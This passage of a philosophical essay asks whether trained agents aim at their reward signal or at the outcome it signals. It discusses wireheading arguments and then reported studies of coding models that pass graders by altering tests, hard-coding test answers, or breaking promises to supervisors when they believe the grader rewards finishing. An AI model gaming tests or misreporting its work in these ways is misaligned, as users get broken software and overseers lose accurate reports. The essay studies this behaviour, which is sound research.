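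Assumptions 2 and 4 also apply to the planning robot. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that reward follows food, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that reward follows the register. Fetching food is worth 0.9 per trial under either hypothesis. Pressing the button is worth 1 if reward follows the register, and nothing if it follows food. A test press therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If reward does follow the register, the robot gains 0.1 on this trial and on every later one, so with n trials left the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × n, or 0.01n. The test is worthwhile if more than 81 trials are left, so a robot that planned only five trials ahead would never press the button.

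Assumption 3 matters more for the question of content. Cohen thinks a chess program would find "I get reward when I win" far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a program that judges the game, so it would make no effort to test the more complicated one. But an agent that works in the world must understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

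One of the interviewers suggested covering the lens a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent as a signal, perhaps from a button that the designers press. All the data would then fit the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing that button. He concedes that enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

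Critics who follow Turner dispute the first assumption because they deny that trained agents have to think about reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. In its first few attempts at a game, the agent has to work out what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen uses "reward" to mean this kind of observation. He adds that when he says a chess program believes reward comes from winning, he means the same thing as someone who says it simply wants to win.

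This last remark implies that the agent's desire depends on one of its beliefs. If wanting to win is the same as believing that reward comes from winning, an experiment that changes the belief also changes the desire. It is less clear that the agent should change its desire in response to the lens experiment.

### What the lens experiment refutes

The experiment shows what causes the reward, but we need a further premise to infer what the agent aims at. One possible premise is that the agent always aimed at reward, wherever it came from, and has only found a more reliable way to get it. But this premise assumes that the signal reading was true before the agent picked up the paper, so the experiment did nothing to establish it.

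In an online comment, paul_dfr calls this the constitutive interpretation of reward, on which the agent tries to maximise the signal itself. On the alternative, evidential interpretation, the agent tries to maximise something else and uses the signal as evidence about it. Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent whose observations inform it about its goal. They argue that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If designers send a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation could refute this.

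But if the agent is trying to find out its goal, the lens experiment is not evidence against the goal its designers intended. The goal might be a good world, with the camera's reading as evidence of one when nothing covers the lens, or it might be a high reading. Both hypotheses predict that the agent will see a 1 when it holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the lens, so if the odds between them were 3 to 1 before the experiment, they are 3 to 1 afterwards. The experiment refutes only the claim that the reward *always* equals the number on the box, which an agent that understood cameras would not have believed.

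So the agent cannot rule out either the reading or the designers' goal as its own goal. What it does next depends on how plausible it found each one to begin with.

### Reward as evidence of something else

In a talk in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx defended the evidential interpretation as an account of human and animal motivation. Reward seems to have two roles. It must be a simple, probably innate signal that updates our estimates of value, and it must also be what we ultimately try to get. He argues that no single thing in us can fill both roles.

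If reward is the signal from things like food, sex and bodily harm, that signal can drive learning. In that case, though, we pursue science and love only as means of triggering it, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it. But we regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem, and can sometimes stop when we think about it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how we acquired them. Presumably we learned them, but learning needs a target, and the goals were supposed to provide it.

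De Font-Reaulx therefore distinguishes the reward signal from what the mind tries to maximise, a hidden quantity he calls basic value. The signal is evidence of that quantity. He compares this to seeing how far away something is. Light from the object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to represent the object's distance. The representation is about the distance, not the retinal signal. Similarly, a stimulus produces a reward signal, which updates a representation of value that is not about the signal.

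The formal version adds to the usual model of reinforcement learning a parameter θ that the agent cannot observe. This parameter fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of going from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ, treats each reward signal as an observation, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It estimates the value of a course of action by averaging its value under each possible θ, weighted by probability. The textbook model is the special case in which the reward signal equals u_θ(s, a, s′).

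### Why tampering gains nothing

A small example shows why such an agent would not bother to tamper. Suppose it has done something that produces a good outcome with probability 0.5. A signal then reads 1 with probability 0.9 if the outcome is good and 0.1 if it is not. If the signal reads 1, the probability of a good outcome becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the agent writes the 1 itself. The signal would then read 1 whether or not the outcome was good, so both 0.9 and 0.1 in the formula become 1:

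(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The agent knows no more than before, and the outcome is no better. By the agent's own lights, it has gained nothing.

Tampering may even leave the learner worse off. Suppose it can still switch to another plan that yields a good outcome with probability 0.6. If it leaves the signal alone, it keeps the first plan after a 1, when that plan has a 0.9 chance of a good outcome, and switches after a 0. Since it expects each reading half the time, its overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If it has overwritten the signal, the readings no longer help it choose, so the best it can do is switch straight away, for a chance of 0.6.

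Even if the agent could write the 1 and then forget having done so, it would have no reason to. It would end up 90 per cent confident that the outcome was good, when the chance was only 50 per cent. That might appeal to an agent that wanted to be confident, but not to one that wants a good outcome.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence does not wirehead, because by wireheading it would deliberately produce misleading evidence about its own target. The agent can discount a reward of 1 that it wrote itself, as we can discount an optical illusion once we know what causes it.

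The example assumes the agent is certain that its target is the outcome and not the signal, but Cohen and colleagues deny that it could be. Suppose that working raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent works, the signal will read 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The agent could instead write the 1 itself, or it could work and also write the 1.

| What the agent does | Value if its goal is a good outcome | Value if its goal is a reading of 1 |
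|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Writes the 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Works and writes the 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the learner must choose between pursuing the outcome and writing the 1, it will write the 1 if it gives a probability above about 0.54 to the reading being its goal. If it can do both, even a very small probability makes writing the 1 worthwhile. The only drawback is losing an accurate signal to guide its work. So the claim that tampering gains nothing holds only for an agent that gives no probability to the reading being its goal.

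### What makes the hidden quantity the target

In the example, I specified what the signal was evidence of by specifying the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

Different probabilities would give the same signal a different meaning. A second agent might be certain that the signal reads 1 if and only if the thing it wants has happened. When this agent writes the 1 itself, it concludes that it has got what it wanted. Both agents could have received exactly the same signals throughout their lives. The register agent could not have learned the difference from its rewards, because a learner needs some other way of checking the outcome to find out that a signal is right nine times out of ten.

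De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is a functional quantity, a scalar that we define by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. Evidentialism therefore does not require that value exists independently of us, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything makes our representations of value accurate.

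Kurt could dismiss a staged miracle as misleading evidence of holiness whether or not holiness exists. What matters for his behaviour is that he treats the miracle as evidence of something beyond itself. This answers the objection that evidence can mislead only if there is a fact to be misled about. According to that objection, if nothing makes a representation of value accurate, a reward of 1 that the learner writes for itself cannot make the representation less accurate.

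The reply works because we already know that Kurt's representations are about holiness. We cannot learn this from their functional role, which is to move him more strongly as they increase, because a state that represented only his own feelings of reverence could play the same role. In the register agent, estimates of value play that role, and it is still an open question whether they are about food or the register. The comparison with sight does not settle this. Someone who misjudges the distance to a glass will miss it when reaching for it, which gives us a reason to say that the representation was about the distance. A representation of value may have no comparable way to fail if nothing in the world has to make it accurate.

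### Values as a summary of reward signals

Wentworth and Lorell make a similar proposal in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, and they do say what the hidden quantity is. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. The squirgle is "a thing" because the images can be described much more briefly as views of one object than one by one. In their view, a person's values are real in the same sense. They are whatever consistent set of valuations gives the most compact description of the reward signals the person's brain receives.

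This lets them distinguish learning about one's values from changing them. A viewer who notices a feathery patch that was there all along has changed only their beliefs, whereas the appearance of a different squirgle is a change in the squirgle itself. Similarly, someone who thinks he values power may learn that he is, and always would have been, too squeamish to step on others to get it. Wentworth and Lorell count it as a change in values when people's reward signals change for long periods, as happens when they age or have children. They admit that the signals might have no compact description, in which case there would be no values to learn about.

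They also use the screen to explain wireheading. If half of the television turns blue, the viewer concludes that the set is broken, not that half the squirgle has become a blue square. Likewise, someone who feels a rush from a drug should conclude that the drug is interfering with the signal. One commenter replies that some people simply say they like the drug. On this commenter's view, people decide whether the rush is interference based on whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug appeals to them, so calling it interference does not reveal what they really want.

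We can apply the proposal to the register agent after 1,000 trials with food and 3,000 presses of the switch. "The robot values a 1 in the register" is a short description, but it only repeats the signals it is meant to explain, like describing the squirgle by saying that the screen shows what it shows. This counts against the signal reading. On the outcome reading, the robot values food and the switch causes a fault in the register. On one version of the either-or reading, the robot values food or the pressing of the switch. Both descriptions mention food and the switch, and neither is obviously shorter. The viewer can blame the television because blue screens are a familiar fault in other sets, but the robot has only one register and has never seen another one fail, so these two readings do equally well.

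### Signals that mislead systematically

Unreliable evidence can still be useful if its errors cancel out. De Font-Reaulx shows that an ordinary learning rule, which moves an estimate towards each signal, reaches the right estimates if the signal is correct on average for each step, even without explicit reasoning about probabilities. He acknowledges that this fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as when an agent's target is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar.

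Suppose fruit has a basic value of 0.8 and sweets have a basic value of 0.2, but the signals average 0.5 for fruit and 0.9 for sweets. The agent's estimates will settle at 0.5 and 0.9, so it will keep choosing sweets however much it learns. An agent whose target was sugar would make the same estimates and choices. This is a problem for evidentialism as an account of content as well as of learning, because nothing in how the first agent learns or acts gives us a reason to say that its target is health.

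People have other sources of evidence. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The information changes the estimate without any new reward signal. If a person's tastes, reading and reflection all tend to correct one another toward healthy food, that is some reason to think health was the target. The register agent and a rat that prefers saccharin have no such second source of evidence.

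The learning rule also matters for tampering. A rational agent discounts a 1 that it wrote itself, but the ordinary rule treats every 1 the same. The planning robot's estimate rose to 0.9375 after four button presses, and it would have done so even if the robot had known why the register read 1. De Font-Reaulx's conclusion therefore applies to agents whose knowledge of a signal's source can stop the signal from changing their estimates. People seem to be somewhere in between, since a person can know that scrolling is a waste of time and still feel drawn to the phone.

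### Reward numbers and preferences

Cohen and de Font-Reaulx disagree about what an agent should conclude from a number. If, as Abel and Ho hold, the number gets its meaning from preferences, the disagreement can't be settled from the number alone. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language, meaning its forms and the rules for combining them, and preferences to its semantics. In decision theory, multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. The agent in the Bayesian example would make the same choices if a good outcome were worth 10 and a bad one 3, instead of 1 and 0. So two different sets of numbers can mean the same thing, just as an active and a passive sentence can.

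The robot's training rewards fit more than one set of preferences, as with the register agent. On this account, saying that the reward of 1 stood for food means that the robot ranks fetching food above pressing the button. We still have to explain what gives the robot that ranking before it has faced the choice.

Abel and Ho report a theorem that in any finite environment of the usual kind, some division of behaviors into good and bad cannot be expressed with rewards that depend only on the current step. Suppose a robot always passes through two rooms, and the good behaviors are turning left in both or turning right in both. Turning left in both must earn more than turning left and then right, so turning left in the second room must earn more than turning right there. But turning right in both must earn more than turning right and then left, which requires the opposite. Basic value in de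 Font-Reaulx's model also depends on single steps, so it could not represent this target, however good the evidence.

An agent must also distinguish things in order to rank them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up the possibilities when it plans. Her example is Masha, who has given up the religion she grew up in but still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. This question leads her to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would, so Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, even though her explicit values are secular.

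A robot that plans in terms of full and empty trays, and has no category for the state of its register, would in this sense be concerned with food. This modestly supports the outcome reading, but Aronowitz allows that such divisions can also come from habit, error or the layout of a building. She also restricts her argument to agents with limited powers of thought. The idealised agent that Cohen and colleagues describe distinguishes the box from the camera as soon as it thinks of both, and then needs some other reason to prefer one to the other.

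## Language models that satisfy the grader instead of doing the task

The register agent and the agent with the camera are imaginary, but companies now train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in a similar way. The model writes software, an automatic grader checks it, usually by running tests, and the result becomes the reward. Here the outcome is software that does what the user asked for, and the reward signal is the grader's "pass". The grader sometimes passes software that doesn't do what the user asked, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

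### Training against a grader

In one common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the update makes attempts more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If one of the passing programs works and the other only gives the right answers to the inputs in the tests, both count as +0.75. Whether a program works affects the update only through the grader, just as food affected the robot's estimates only through the register.

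*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately built this gap into training. The experiment trained small models on 1,461 programming problems. The reward combined a pass from a leaky grader with a bonus for laying out the reasoning correctly. A strict grader checked the same programs, but its results never affected the reward.

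### Passing the tests without solving the problem

A correct program normally passes its tests, so a pass alone doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or took a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the description might require a function to return 2 for a certain input when the test expects 3. They told the models to follow the description when the two conflicted and not to change the tests, so every pass involved a shortcut. Some models altered the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

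ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 349 real software repair tasks and 103 shorter problems. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the shorter problems. When the alteration was instead an added test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5's pass rate depended heavily on its instructions and the other actions available to it.

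| Impossible tasks with contradictory tests | Change in conditions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Stricter prompt, telling the model to stop and point out faulty tests | From 92% to 1% |
| Repair tasks | Stricter prompt of the same kind | From 66% to 54% |
| Repair tasks, strict prompt | Added option to stop and flag the task for a person | From 54% to 9% |

The last row is evidence against a simple drive to pass, because flagging the task ends the run without a pass. The option to flag had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3, whose rate fell from 49 to 12 per cent, but much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A model that expected its graders to approve of flagging would also flag the task, so the result doesn't rule out a drive for approval.

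*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 larger programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. Agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

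Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. A poor programmer who sincerely wanted a working kernel would also leave a gap, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. How a model passed the tests is better evidence. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the tests, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that a language model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that hidden tests added little.

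METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It gave no percentage and noted that prompts can affect the rate. METR was trying to estimate the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust, but the difference shows how much a model's score can overstate the work it has done.

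### What quiets a coding agent

After training, engineers fix the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. From then on it receives no reward, and nothing that happens in one session makes a behaviour more likely in the next. The model therefore fails Whyte's reinforcement condition, as the robot did after engineers froze its policy. A test result can still change what the model does later in the same session, but the effect lasts only as long as the record of that session.

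This leaves quenching, and the only sign of it is that the model stops working. In the register agent, the 1 both rewarded the robot and turned off its drive. In a typical coding run, the grader checks the finished work, so even in training the reward comes after the model has stopped and cannot be what turned off its drive. At most, a sign that a pass is likely, such as the model's own tests passing, can do that.

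On Russell's theory, the purpose of a behaviour-cycle is the result that ends it. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands, edit code and submit its work. Its cycle starts when it receives a bug report and ends when it submits. To apply the theory, we need to know whether it submits when its tests pass or when the bug is fixed.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) examined the second possibility. They saved the agent's code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw, on each version to find when a correct fix first existed. The table gives medians for repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects.

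| Model | Step at which a correct fix first existed | Further steps before stopping | Share of the run spent after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

So fixing the bug does not end the cycle. Across the settings Cim and colleagues analysed, the agents spent about half to two thirds of the extra steps on checks such as running tests. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong one. This doesn't refute the outcome reading, because a fix can be correct without the agent knowing it, just as the desire of the woman with cherries in her handbag was fulfilled without her knowing.

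Passing tests does not end the cycle either. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. With one kind of agent software, it then submitted the code it already had in 80 to 87 per cent of these runs. When they asked it, just after the tests first passed, whether it wanted to submit, it said yes in only 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases. In 61 to 72 per cent of the cases where it continued, the code already passed the hidden tests. In the rest, its own tests had passed but the bug was not fixed. Cases where the tests pass but the bug remains separate the two candidates, and the agent usually carried on whether or not the bug was fixed.

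The instructions may explain some of this, since they told the agent to test unusual cases before finishing. But replacing that step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced the cost of the runs by only 8.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues then trained the model further on its own runs, cut off once its tests had passed twice on the same code. After this training, the model stopped sooner and its runs cost about 30 per cent less. The share of bugs it fixed fell by about one percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out a loss of quality.

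On Russell's theory, this training gave the agent the new purpose of seeing its tests pass twice. It seems more natural to say that the agent kept the same purpose and became less cautious. Someone who checks the front door once and someone who checks it three times may both just want it locked.

Some agents also stop when they have neither done the task nor satisfied the grader. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks in which an obstacle, such as files they had no permission to change, made progress impossible without outside help. In 98.6 per cent of runs the agents gathered enough evidence of this, on average by about the eighth step. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and in 34 per cent of runs they used up all 80 steps. When they could hand the problem to a person, they made an average of 17.5 more calls and used up all 80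 steps in 6.7 per cent of runs.

By Russell's definition, the purpose of a run that ended in a handover was to hand over the problem. Russell could instead call the handover an interruption, but Kenny's objection to that clause would apply here too. On the same tasks without the handover option, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a limit on the run in 90 per cent of cases, and the two GPT-5.6 models never did.

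Perhaps an agent stops when it believes its work is good enough, like the imagined robot whose drive turned off because of a belief. That would explain why the agent checks its work. But the belief could be either that the bug is fixed or that the grader will pass the code, and the agent would run the same tests in both cases.

### Beliefs about the grader

An experiment can separate these two beliefs by changing what a model thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. Both copies then had to promise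 a supervisor not to use a tool that would let them finish a coding task.

The test used two versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This suggests that the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

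The invented documents may have had other effects on the models, and the evidence comes from a single training run. On some other coding tasks, the change between early and late versions was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid further changes to itself. The second kind of model could follow the grader closely while its drive was for something else.

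### Two criteria, one model

Such a language model has no explicit list of value estimates like the planning robot's. The nearest equivalent is what its choices depend on, and by that criterion the late version of o3 had a drive for the grader's approval, at least in the promise task. On a theory based on selection, the drive is instead for whichever effect caused training to preserve the behaviour. The two criteria can give conflicting answers, as they do for two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

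Redwood trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with tests, and both learned to pass by altering the tests. Training preserved this behaviour because it led to passes, even though the code didn't work. A selection theory therefore supports the view that both models' drives are about the reward signal, at least for this behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's programming style followed what it believed the grader preferred. They compared the two sets of invented documents as before, this time with a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version Redwood had trained. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

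| Criterion | Redwood's gpt-oss-120b | Redwood's Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing satisfaction, with weights fixed | No basic desire | No basic desire |
| What training selected the shortcut for | A pass | A pass |
| What now guides its choices | Largely, beliefs about the grader | Mostly not beliefs about the grader |

The two criteria agree about the first model and seem to disagree about the second. Kimi K2.5 may have learned a narrow habit of altering tests without any general interest in passing. The documents, which described OpenAI's grader and leaders, may also have had little relevance to a model made by another company.

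Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking in the training of its own models as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead it to misbehave in other situations. This effect is wider than a habit would suggest, but it does not show that the model has come to want passes.

### The case for withholding a verdict

All of these criteria assume that the agent has a drive with a particular content. The register agent had one by stipulation, but nobody has shown that a coding agent does. Its behaviour might come from many separate habits, such as running tests after an edit, each depending on the text in the model's context. If so, the question of whether "its drive" is for working code or for a pass has no answer.

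Or a model might have several drives, each active in different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a behavior that appears on particular kinds of input, not as a fixed trait. They suggest that in ordinary conversation a model might rely on what usually pleases users, while in tasks that resemble its training it might reason about graders. GPT-5's results fit this picture, since it rarely took shortcuts on short problems with a strict prompt but often did on repair tasks.

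How much this variation matters depends on what it takes to represent a goal. Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, contrasts two views. Instrumentalists hold that a system represents a goal if its behaviour shows the right pattern, so attributing a goal to it already requires some coherence. Realists hold that the system must have real internal representations, which could exist even if its actions undermined one another. Shea argues that realists should make coherence a requirement for agency, so that an agent must have fairly stable ways of weighing its goals against each other.

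No simple goal explains GPT-5's behaviour across prompts and tasks. On short problems, the model nearly always obeyed a strict prompt that told it to stop if a test was wrong. An instrumentalist who looked only at these results might conclude that its goal was to follow the prompt, which is neither the outcome reading nor the signal reading. But the model took shortcuts more than 85 per cent of the time under a looser prompt that told it only to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and 54 per cent of the time on repair tasks under the strict prompt. The instrumentalist therefore has reason to attribute goals to it only within a narrow range of conditions, or not at all.

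A realist could look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal representations in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish training tasks by how easy they are to exploit. Intervening against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model represents the grader and uses that representation, but not yet that it has a drive for the grader's approval, since a programmer who wants software to work also thinks about how a customer will test it. The model might represent both working code and a passing grade, with no stable way of choosing between them when they conflict.

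Varied behaviour is not enough to show that a model has no drive. Shea notes that people are often incoherent too, and he treats coherence as a matter of degree. Someone may cheat at cards but not on an exam, and still want to do well at both. Withholding a verdict also has a drawback. If a model has no drive with a content, then when it passes the tests without fixing the bug, it lets down its user but doesn't fail to get anything it wanted.

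We may still be able to draw a conclusion about one kind of task. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 changed its behaviour by 78 percentage points when only its beliefs about the grader and the company's leaders had changed, and it followed the grader. If content depends on what guides choice, this supports the signal reading for that task, provided the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. The early version changed by 16 points, which doesn't clearly support either reading.
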